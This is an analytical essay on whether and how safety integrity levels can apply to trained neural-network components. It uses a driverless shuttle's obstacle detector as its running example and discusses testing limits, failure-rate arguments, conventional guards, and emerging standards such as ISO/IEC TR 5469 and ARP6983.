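Much of a typical network's inference code is a loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. A single image runs this loop many thousands of times and produces totals both above and below zero, so it covers both branches. An empty street, a street with a person in it and a corrupted file might cover the remaining lines. The team could then report 100% statement and branch coverage without having tested the detector on a child, a wheelchair or a night scene. Coverage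 can't reveal these gaps because no line of code deals with any of these cases. MC/DC adds little, since networks typically have few decisions for it to examine.

Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the detector useless. Code review and static analysis would still produce the same findings, and suitable images could still bring coverage to 100%. Because this evidence would look the same for a good detector and a useless one, an assessor can't use it to tell which she has.

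Static analysis of the inference code can find an instruction that reads past the end of an array. The nearest equivalent for the weights is a mathematical proof about the network's outputs, such as a proof that small changes to an image will never change the result. Bloomfield and Rushby, in the June 2025 revision of their report, write that such proofs have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems and not to the object detector of a self-driving car. They also doubt that robustness is the right property to prove, because accuracy is what matters. For example, a network that failed to detect wheelchair users however the image varied would still count as robust on those images.

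### Testing against requirements

A tester who sees a valve close at 9 bar can expect it to close at 10 bar too, because she has read the code and knows that a single comparison decides both cases. Each test therefore covers a range of inputs. When a neural network recognizes a pedestrian in one image, she has no such reason to expect it to recognize a pedestrian in the next. Researchers have made networks misclassify images by changing them too slightly for people to notice, and misread real traffic signs by putting small stickers on them.

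Tests on images drawn at random from the operational profile can still measure how often the network errs, because the detector has a probability of failure in the same sense as the vessel's program. ISO/IEC includes probabilistic testing among the IEC techniques that apply to AI, if the developers define a target probability and a suitable test set. Testing is the only one of the seven steps that gives direct evidence about the weights, and that evidence is about their behavior rather than the care taken to produce them.

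### Why assurance depends on understanding

Even if only behavior matters, testing more isn't enough for demanding targets, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain. American cars have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles. If self-driving cars were limited to one per billion miles, then at an average of 30 miles per hour they could have at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to 10⁻⁷. They think the public might want cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a target at least as strict as the one for airliners. Testing alone can't demonstrate such rates, so aircraft makers also examine the design for faults.

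The examination covers three properties. *Intent* means that the specification meets the safety requirements. *Correctness* means that the implementation meets the specification. *Innocuity* means that nothing in the implementation that doesn't come from the requirements, such as unused library functions, could do harm. An assessor can check all three for the shuttle's inference code. For the weights, she has no detailed specification with which to check intent or correctness. Innocuity is no easier to check, because she can't separate the weights that serve a requirement from those that don't.

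Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody understands most trained components well enough for this examination. Developers arrive at the weights by experiment and hope that a network which works on its training examples will work on similar ones, but they have no strong method to guarantee this. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in matching groups of neurons to recognizable concepts, but consider it some way short of what assurance requires. If that research eventually lets an engineer explain why a detector will recognize people in every relevant scene, their objection will no longer hold.

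Careful control of the training data gives developers only partial control of the trained network. For example, the developers of a system that makes decisions about people might remove race from the data to prevent bias, but the network might then use postal codes as a substitute. One suggested alternative is to assign race at random during training. Similarly, a pedestrian detector could learn to rely on sidewalks and crossings, which appear in most images of pedestrians, and then miss someone on a highway.

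The objection is weaker where the reliability target is modest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for some AI applications that pose no immediate danger to life, though they add that typical AI benchmarks don't meet that standard. For critical uses, they would rather put simpler, conventionally engineered safeguards around the trained component than rely on it alone.

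### When the probability of perfection is zero

If P is the probability that a program is perfect and q is the highest PFD of an imperfect program, the probability of surviving n demands is at least P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ. This bound shows how much an assessor loses when she can't believe that dangerous faults are absent.

For the shuttle, a demand is an encounter with a pedestrian in its path, and a dangerous failure is one in which the detector doesn't report the pedestrian in time for the shuttle to brake.

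Suppose testers have seen the detector fail in this way. It is then certain that these weights can cause a dangerous failure, so P is zero and only (1 − q)ⁿ is left. If the detector fails in one encounter in 10,000, its chance of getting through a million encounters is

(1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each with ten encounters a day, would reach a million encounters in 100 days and miss about 100 people. A conventional program with the same q and a P of 0.9 would have at least a 90% chance of missing nobody.

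Without that floor, the detector would need a PFD of about 10⁻⁷ to have the same 90% chance. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters without a miss.

A conventional program's P also drops to zero when it fails dangerously, but once its developers have corrected the mistake, the new version may well have no dangerous faults. The shuttle's developers can add the missed images to the training set, and the new weights will probably handle those images better. But retraining gives no reason to think that the detector will no longer miss anyone. If every earlier version turned out to miss people, that record is evidence that the next version will too.

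The argument applies only to errors that defeat the safety function. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, report that machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent, while safety standards may require fewer than one unsafe failure in ten million hours. They warn that such error rates could mean many failures an hour in a self-driving car. But a detector that errs on 2% of images doesn't necessarily miss 2% of people, because each person appears in many images. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing someone in ten images in a row would be 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷. In practice they aren't independent, since a dark coat that hides someone in one image is still dark in the next. An assessor should therefore set P to zero only when she knows, or has good reason to believe, that some errors last long enough to stop the shuttle from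 braking.

This argument does not show that P is zero for a detector that has passed every test so far. But the assessor has little basis for assigning P a high value, because the reviews and coverage figures concern the code rather than the trained weights.

Some small networks avoid this problem because they can be checked across all their possible inputs. Suppose a network decides whether to close the vessel's valve from a pressure and a rate of change that each take one of 256 values. A computer can quickly compare the network's output with the specification for all 65,536 possible inputs. For somewhat larger networks, a formal proof may cover the whole input range. If the specification is safe and the check is sound, P can be as high as for hand-written code, even though nobody can say what any individual weight means.

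Software that detects pedestrians in camera images cannot be tested on every possible image. Even a grayscale image of ten by ten pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms. A proof would not require testing each one, but it would require a mathematical definition of which images contain a pedestrian.

### Where the standards draw the boundary

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI. One row in its software architecture table reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which refers to using AI to correct faults while the system is running. The standard recommends against this at SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, treats the row as guidance on AI in general. The row's wording is narrower and doesn't cover the shuttle's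 detector, which doesn't correct faults. A team that reads the row narrowly still has to satisfy all the other tables, and several of them require evidence that the weights can't provide.

The railway software standard EN 50716 also has a table row for AI and machine learning. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the committee makes no recommendation for or against them at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1. It also plans an amendment that would acknowledge their potential in areas that aren't safety-critical and explain that the table doesn't strictly apply to support tools.

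TR 5469 has a more general scheme. ISO/IEC sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether developers can meet existing safety standards:

| Class | Can developers meet existing standards? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | They can use those standards as they are |
| II | Only partly | They can identify further methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction |
| III | No | No suitable set of methods was known in January 2024 |

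A single component can contain parts from different classes. ISO/IEC assigns class I to the C++ libraries that run a neural network, while deep learning models, which have many layers of weights, are more likely to be in class II or III. The inference code and the weights in the shuttle's detector therefore fall in different classes.

The classes depend on what engineers can verify, not on whether the software learned from data. If they can analyze and verify the weights after training, or extract the rule the network learned and build it into ordinary software, ISO/IEC allows them to treat the result as class I. The small valve network could qualify. When the weights are too complex to understand and verify, ISO/IEC calls assessing them "a major challenge".

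One of ISO/IEC's examples of class II is a neural network that uses camera images to help a car decide when to brake. The example raises questions about seven properties, including how to specify a pedestrian's appearance in an image and whether small disturbances can change the output. ISO/IEC puts the network in class II because developers can still find methods that address these properties. But the published analysis covers only specification, and its measures, which are the coverage and distribution of the data and the quality of the labels, don't yield a failure rate. Placing a detector in class II is therefore a judgment that the additional methods will be good enough, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that their effectiveness varies between applications.

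IEC adopts these classes in the drafts of the standard's third edition, where Part 4 defines "software technology classes". The draft scope of Part 1 covers class I algorithms, and covers class II algorithms when the standard is used together with the specification TS 22440. Part of TS 22440, which ISO/IEC lists as *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. The draft scope gives no way to apply the standard to class III algorithms. However, a note allows the concept of a SIL to apply to hardware that runs algorithms of any class, so a supplier could quote a SIL for a processor while the network running on it has none.

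The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, differs in that it names all three classes, but the sentence is so garbled that a reader can't tell whether the software requirements apply to classes II and III. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions. IEC may have corrected these problems in the final text, so developers should check the published edition before relying on either draft.

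### What conventional practice still covers

McDermid and Jia argue that established safety and software engineering are still relevant. They describe an "AI sandwich" of three layers. At the top, safety engineers analyze hazards and derive requirements. In the middle, machine learning specialists collect data and train the model. At the bottom, software engineers apply coding standards and static analysis to the code the specialists use.

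McDermid and Jia's case study is a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations included doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in dose can harm the patient. The first version recommended such a change at some point for 35% of patients, whereas clinicians made one for 2.6%. After identifying the hazard, McDermid and Jia gave the system information about the previous dose and penalized large changes during training. The figure fell to 7.87%.

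Conventional hazard analysis succeeded here, because it identified what the developers needed to change in training. The improved system still recommended sudden changes about three times as often as the clinicians made them, and the evidence that it was safer came from measuring its recommendations. McDermid and Jia also ran a static analysis tool on the Python code and required it to report no programming errors. This was a sensible check, but the code for the first version could have passed it too.

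The data pipeline and tools deserve the same attention as the code. Suppose the shuttle's training program stores colors in the order red, green, blue, and its inference code reads them as blue, green, red. The network then receives every image with red and blue swapped, and the detector may miss people it recognized easily in training. An interface specification, a review and a simple test would catch this mistake. Version control can show which data produced which weights, and ISO/IEC recommends analyzing each step of training for ways it could go wrong. According to ISO/IEC, the usual training frameworks are off-the-shelf products that are difficult to certify, but a certified tool can convert a finished model into a form that runs on the vehicle.

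These methods can prevent dangerous failures, so they are worth using even though the weights remain opaque. They could also justify a systematic capability (SC) grade for the inference code, which does the arithmetic. But a buyer who sees "SC 3" on a detector's software might assume that the grade covers how well the detector recognizes people, when an assessor has examined only the inference code.

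McDermid and Jia think integrity levels might still apply to the code but find it much harder to see how they could apply to the training. To assign methods to SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4, a committee has to rank them by how much they reduce risk. Developers have several ways to collect data, train a model and check it, but McDermid and Jia see no obvious way to rank these methods. They conclude that the two professions either have a long way to go before they can fully support SILs for machine learning or will have to accept that the concept doesn't readily apply.

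## What a level could claim for a trained component

Suppose the driverless shuttle has to brake before it hits anything in its path, and this function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Its target PFH is then 10⁻⁷, the upper edge of the SIL 3 band. Suppose the shuttle also meets an obstacle about once an hour, so its failure rates per hour and per obstacle are about the same. The trained detector now has to find every kind of obstacle, including people.

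A supplier could label a trained obstacle detector with a failure rate, or with a grade for how carefully the developers collected the data and trained the network. The supplier could also give it no level and rest the safety claim on other equipment. Railways have so far avoided this choice because, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they don't currently use AI for critical tasks such as detecting an obstacle on the track.

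### A share of the failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a level should claim a failure rate for a trained component. They regard a machine learning model as a statistical model that training fits to data, like a straight line fitted to points on a graph. Such a model will sometimes be wrong, so they allot it part of the rate of random dangerous failures that a SIL allows. The hazard analysis sets the SIL in the usual way, because it treats the control system as a black box.

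The shuttle's designer might divide the 10⁻⁷ per hour equally between the hardware and the model. The label on the detector would then mean that it misses fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁸ obstacles per hour, or one every 20 million hours.

Braband and Schäbe illustrate the method with a classifier that sorts objects into two classes by a single measurement. They assume that the measurement follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each class. For the shuttle, let the measurement be a score that is low for an obstacle and high for a clear path. With invented figures, obstacles average 20 and clear paths average 50, both with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier reports an obstacle whenever the score is 30 or less, so it misses any obstacle that scores above 30:

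chance of a miss = 1 − Φ((30 − 20) / 5) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 2.3%.

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value is below its mean plus x standard deviations. A false alarm occurs when a clear path's score falls at least four standard deviations below its average, which happens about three times in 100,000.

Developers don't know the true means and spreads, so they estimate them from samples. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a confidence bound that makes the classifier look worse, in this case a higher mean score for obstacles and a wider spread. (Their printed formulas move the means in the opposite direction from their text, which would make the classifier look better. The figures below follow the text.) Each bound has a small chance, γ, of lying on the wrong side of the true value. If α is the chance of a miss, the model's share of the budget has to cover α + 2γ.

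At SIL 1, which allows a PFD of up to 0.1, they give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, and divide the latter into an α of 0.025 and a γ of 0.0125. The table applies this to samples of obstacles that happen to have a mean of exactly 20 and a standard deviation of exactly 5:

| Obstacles in the sample | Cautious mean | Cautious spread | Chance of a miss at a threshold of 30 | Threshold needed for 2.5% |
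|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values known | 20 | 5 | 2.3% | 29.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.1 | 5.1 | 2.6% | 30.1 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 3.3% | 30.7 |
| 30 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 13% | 35.9 |

With 30 examples, a classifier that seems to meet its budget might miss five times as many obstacles as the budget allows. Raising the threshold to 35.9 fixes this but causes more false alarms. With a thousand examples, a small adjustment is enough. At SIL 1, then, the error from learning the parameters from data is manageable.

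The shuttle's budget is a million times smaller. Dividing it in the same proportions gives an α of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the threshold has to be about 5.45 standard deviations above the obstacles' mean, at 47.3. Clear paths average 50, so the shuttle would brake for 29% of them. This assumes the true means and spreads are known. With estimates from 10,000 obstacles, a cautious estimate of the chance of a miss at this threshold is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than four times α.

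A better sensor could separate the two classes further, but the designer would still rely on the shape of the bell curve where she has no data. Suppose one obstacle in a million is a black trailer at dusk, and the detector scores such trailers like clear paths. At a threshold of 47.3 it misses about 71% of them, which adds 7 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of a miss, or 14 times the model's budget. A sample of 10,000 obstacles has a 99% chance of containing no such trailer.

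Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because a real project would have to justify the distribution. They also cite four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All four have the same usual summary statistics to at least two decimal places, but one follows a curve and another has a single point far from the rest. A developer who checked only the statistics would accept the same straight line for all of them. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, but the proof does not show that the training images represent the obstacles the shuttle will meet.

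They end by imagining a developer who gets some points on a plane, already sorted into two classes, and knows only that the decision is safety-related at some SIL. They ask under what assumptions she could make a safety argument that meets a recognized standard, and how she could check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can answer this for two dimensions, they write, at least some kinds of AI can't be used in safety-related applications. At the time, they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

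Counting misses directly avoids the bell curve, but reaching 95% confidence would require 60 million encounters without a miss. That would take 1,000 shuttles more than 16 years if each met ten obstacles a day. The streets would change in that time, and each retraining would restart the count.

### Whether frozen weights fail at random

Braband and Schäbe justify the budget by saying that an AI system's software behaves randomly and so contributes random failures, whereas ordinary software has only systematic errors. That is wrong for a model with frozen weights, which repeats each mistake whenever it receives the same image. Under the IEC's definitions, such failures are systematic.

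*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defends the random view on the grounds that all modeling based on machine learning is stochastic. Chance enters during training because the developers draw a sample of images and the network usually starts from random weights, so a second training run would produce a detector with different blind spots. But this randomness ends when the developers freeze the weights, just as it ends for the pressure vessel's program once a tired programmer has typed 80 instead of 8.

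*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes to the other extreme. It argues that because software failures are systematic, measuring them as random failures is technically infeasible and doesn't help uncover the design problems that cause them. It is right about design problems, since a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ wouldn't reveal that the detector has trouble with trailers at dusk. But a systematic failure can still have a probability. The detector's failures are systematic, but they occur at random because it encounters obstacles at random. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a failure probability for a frozen network by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood use the same formula for hand-written code.

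Designers can add a second valve to cover for a broken one, but a second copy of a shuttle's obstacle detector misses the same parked trailer as the first. Hardware failures are usually spread out over time, while a trailer left on the shuttle's route for a week creates the same dangerous encounter on every lap. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) conjectures that engineers could treat a trained component like hardware whose failure probability varies with temperature. A valve's maker can publish failure rates for a few temperatures, but the detector's supplier would need a rate for every combination of light, weather and obstacle that matters, without knowing the complete list.

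Still, giving the model a share of the budget corrects a fault in the usual calculation, which omits software and so treats its failure rate as zero. Pai includes the network in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The same fault tree leaves out errors in the hand-written software around the network, as the recommended practice requires.

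### Failures per image and failures per obstacle

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing toward a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in two taxi operations out of 10,000. As the aircraft approaches, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is below the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so Pai requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images.

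The images aren't independent, as Pai acknowledges, because each one shows almost the same scene as the one before. In the extreme case, glare that spoils one image spoils all 12. The network could then meet its 10% requirement while the system missed one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai answers that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must verify them with real sequences of images. This works if the testers check the requirement for whole taxi operations as well as the one for single images. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the whole-operation requirement would take about 15,000 representative taxi operations without a missed sign, which is feasible because the system only backs up the pilots and its target is modest.

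A failure rate for AI therefore needs a careful definition. In a 2019 talk to German safety engineers, Putzer proposed a quantity called λ_AI. Braband and Schäbe describe it as similar to the hazard rate in functional safety, but complain that Putzer gives no concise definition. A usable definition would have to specify whether a failure is a missed image or a missed obstacle, which operational profile the rate applies to, and how much confidence the evidence gives. Otherwise two suppliers could quote 10% and 0.02% for the sign detector and both be right.

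*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) converts levels in several industries directly into approximate hourly failure rates, such as 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D and 10⁻⁹ for level A in aviation. A reader who applied its table to the shuttle's detector would get a number without learning what counts as a failure. RTCA also rejects assigning failure rates to its software levels.

### A list of methods graded by level

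A SIL 3 grade for the detector could instead mean that its developers used the methods for data collection, training and evaluation that a committee had assigned to SIL 3. An assessor could check this before the shuttle carried passengers by looking for images of every required condition, independent checks of the labels, and proof that no test image was in the training set.

Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, propose grading the difficulty of a component's task as well as what depends on it. They assess how varied the component's inputs are and how far its outputs are non-deterministic. They combine this assessment with the ordinary SIL to give an "AI-SIL", which guides the choice of methods. The shuttle's detector would presumably get a stricter grade on a busy street than in an empty tunnel, even if a miss were equally dangerous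 in both. This is a sensible way to direct effort, but the grade describes the detector's task, and the proposal rests on worked examples, without measurements of how often components at each grade fail.

Klüver, Greisbach and Kindermann grade compliance instead. Developers or safety experts enter how fully a system meets a set of requirements, and a small "self-enforcing" neural network calculates the SIL that the system can achieve. The SIL still summarizes how well those people think the system meets the requirements.

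ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, in 2024. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes it as covering safety over the whole life cycle of AI development and deployment. The SAE document is an information report with general methods and no mandatory requirements. TS 22440, the specification for industrial equipment, was still partly in draft in April 2026. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that TR 5469, the predecessor of TS 22440, is purely informative. He adds that courts may still take such a document as a guide to how the profession thinks engineers should work.

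### The aviation standard

The most detailed attempt is in aviation, where a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, is writing a standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides for the American regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the seventh draft. The first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and in late October EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, listed the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also describes it as a draft.

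The committee grades development objectives by the safety effect of a failure, much as RTCA does in DO-178C. The development process is shaped like a W, made of two Vs. In the first V, developers prepare the data and train the model. In the second, engineers convert the trained model to run on the aircraft and show that its behavior hasn't changed. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the guidance doesn't aim to prescribe specific tools or methods, so developers have some freedom in meeting the objectives.

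The standard's first issue covers only models trained in advance on labeled data, and only up to level C. In aviation, the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷ would call for level B, so an aircraft maker couldn't use it for a detector with a comparable job.

Regulators have been just as cautious. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European regulator, EASA, will not at first accept machine learning in items at level A or B. They attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The American regulator began at level D with a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have shown that machine learning is compatible with conventional development assurance up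 to level C for a few applications, including classifying runway signs.

A committee would have a basis for extending the objectives to level A if it knew by what factor meeting more of them reduced missed obstacles. The slides don't include that factor or any failure data. They describe the limit at level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

When the committee couldn't agree on whether trained models have failure rates at all, Pai (2023) asked a mailing list of safety engineers for help in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. Opinions divided as they do over conventional software. EASA's draft guidance accepted failure rates for trained models, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on software.

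The 2025 slides offer some support for both answers. On one slide, a deployed model "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, which is the traditional view of software. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at certain thresholds and an accepted amount of error. The two statements are compatible only if a "correct" model may make some errors. For example, a sign detector that misses the sign in 9% of images is correct under Pai's requirement, which allows 10%. The model is judged either correct or incorrect, but the requirement used to judge it includes a failure probability.

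EASA's guidance also includes a number among its process objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that applicants have to quantify bounds on generalization, or how much worse a model might perform on new inputs than on those it learned from. Pai calculates such a bound for the sign detector with a standard inequality. About 26,400 independent images are enough to estimate its error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of being further off. Halving that margin quadruples the number of images needed, so estimating an error rate to within 10⁻⁷ by the same inequality would take almost 400 trillion. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods need fewer images. In the most favorable case, where the detector misses nothing, the test would still take tens of millions.

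EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of its guidance, which was open for comment until August 12. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and covers applications in which the human user may be absent. These changes would extend the guidance to more demanding uses, although no one has yet published evidence that meeting its objectives achieves particular failure rates.

Evidence about which development methods produce fewer failures might be easier to get for trained components than for hand-written software. Researchers could train twenty detectors with the methods for SIL 1 and twenty with those for SIL 3, then count how many obstacles each detector misses in the same test images. The equivalent experiment for hand-written software would require forty teams of programmers, which nobody could afford. The results for detectors could provide the ranking of methods that McDermid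 and Jia found missing. But tests can measure failure rates only down to perhaps 10⁻⁴, so anyone using the ranking at 10⁻⁸ would have to assume that it still holds there.

### No level for the model

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid a full assessment of an AI system. One is to use it only where its errors can't cause serious harm. The other is to have a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL check every dangerous decision. The detector would then have no SIL, and the shuttle's owner would claim 10⁻⁷ for the complete braking function based on the parts that engineers know how to assess.

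*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports that Bloomfield and Rushby also favor these safeguards, such as a strongly assured guard or a diverse second system. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers often don't need to assure the AI itself. In their view, a car can use simple rules with radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) to avoid collisions, and use AI to make the driving smoother. On the shuttle, the guard could be a lidar and a short program that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance.

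The Uber accident in Arizona offers some support for simple rules. The car's software never reached a stable classification of the woman it hit, but a guard that brakes for any solid object doesn't have to classify it. Such a guard only helps if it is switched on, and Ladkin reports that Uber had disabled the automatic braking system that Volvo had built into the car in favor of its own.

Giving the detector no level doesn't always remove the need for a number. If the owner claims nothing at all for the detector, she has to assume that it misses every obstacle. The guard then has to meet the target alone, missing fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁸ obstacles per hour if the hardware keeps its half of the budget. If she can show that the detector misses no more than one obstacle in 10,000, the guard may fail to catch up to one in 2,000 of those misses:

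10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The pressure vessel's trip needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and engineers know how to build equipment that good. The detector's part is also testable. Reaching 95% confidence requires 30,000 encounters without a miss, which a trial fleet of ten shuttles would accumulate in about 300 days.

It is harder to show that the guard catches the obstacles the detector misses. Fog can blind a camera and a lidar together. If the guard fails on one in 100 of the detector's misses because of fog, the shuttle hits obstacles at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the target for the whole function. Testing the guard on natural misses would take 6,000 of them. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, the fleet would need 60 million encounters to collect them, as many as it would have needed to test the detector alone. The owner therefore has to argue from the physics of the two sensors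 that they don't fail together, and test the guard deliberately in fog, rain and glare.

Winther and Fredriksen's argument has a similar gap, because it doesn't account for how often the AI makes the safety function act. They consider a plant with an independent safety function, where engineers replace the ordinary control system with AI. They write that safety will be as before, as long as the AI can't interfere with the safety function. But if an AI controller let the pressure vessel exceed its limit every month instead of once in ten years, the same trip would allow a burst about once in 167 years instead of once in 20,000. They also add a monitor that hands control back to the old system when the AI performs badly. They treat it as protection only for reliability, but in this case safety would depend on it too.

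Some plants have no separate safety function and rely on the old control system to keep the process safe. For these, Winther and Fredriksen require evidence that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the old system can then avoid the unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old system fail. They say the key question is how fast the process can change. A shuttle traveling at 5 meters per second and braking at 2.5 meters per second squared stops in 5 meters. A car traveling at 25 meters per second needs about 63 meters even if it brakes twice as hard, so its monitor has to detect a small obstacle from much farther away.

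For other functions, a conventional guard has no simple condition to check. A lidar can measure the distance to a child on the sidewalk, but no short rule can predict whether she is about to run into the road. If the guard stops the shuttle for every child near the curb, the service may be too slow to use. An aircraft in flight can't stop when its guard can't determine whether it is safe to continue. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option and give autonomous driving as an example.

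According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aviation regulator EASA doesn't allow a lower assurance level for a component simply because it sits inside a larger system. Other barriers can still be considered in the safety assessment that sets the level. In Pai's example, missing a sign counts as a minor failure because pilots remain the main protection against taxiing into a restricted area.

### What each answer gives up

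For the shuttle, the three labels compare as follows:

| Label on the detector | What it would mean | Supporting evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure rate | It misses fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁸ obstacles per hour on stated routes | 60 million encounters without a miss, or a statistical model that someone can justify | That future obstacles will resemble the sample, including the rare ones |
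| A grade for methods | Its developers met the SIL 3 objectives for data, training and evaluation | Development records, checks of the labels and test reports | That these methods achieve the target, or do better than those for SIL 2 |
| No level | Nothing about the detector, while the complete function meets 10⁻⁷ | Assurance of the guard, and a modest failure rate for the detector if the design relies on one | That the guard catches what the detector misses |

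A supplier who insists on claiming a failure rate cannot claim the high levels. She can probably support 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per obstacle, which is far short of the shuttle's target, and a buyer whose streets are different needs a new estimate. But the buyer gets a figure that can be used in the safety calculation and that later accidents could show to be wrong.

If the level grades only development methods, the supplier can claim SIL 3 before the shuttle enters service, but the owner gets no estimate of how often the shuttle will hit something. Developers of conventional software have at least some reason to believe that careful work can leave a program with no dangerous faults. The shuttle's developers expect its detector to miss sometimes, so the owner needs to know how often. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a level and a numerical target for trained components, which would prevent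 the level from being used in place of a number.

An owner who relies on a guard gives up some of what the AI could do. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that a monitor that checks the AI's output will reject any action it classifies as unacceptable, even one better than a conventional program would produce. The owner also can't use the AI for tasks where nobody can build a guard.

For a slow shuttle on a fixed route, the guard is the most convincing choice, together with a measured failure rate of about 10⁻⁴ for the detector. Testing can establish the failure rates of both, but the owner still has to argue that the guard and detector don't fail together. A car on a highway may have no adequate guard, and then none of the three labels gives its owner good grounds for claiming 10⁻⁷. The owner could restrict where the car drives or lower its speed until a guard works, or ask the regulator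 to accept a higher accident rate.
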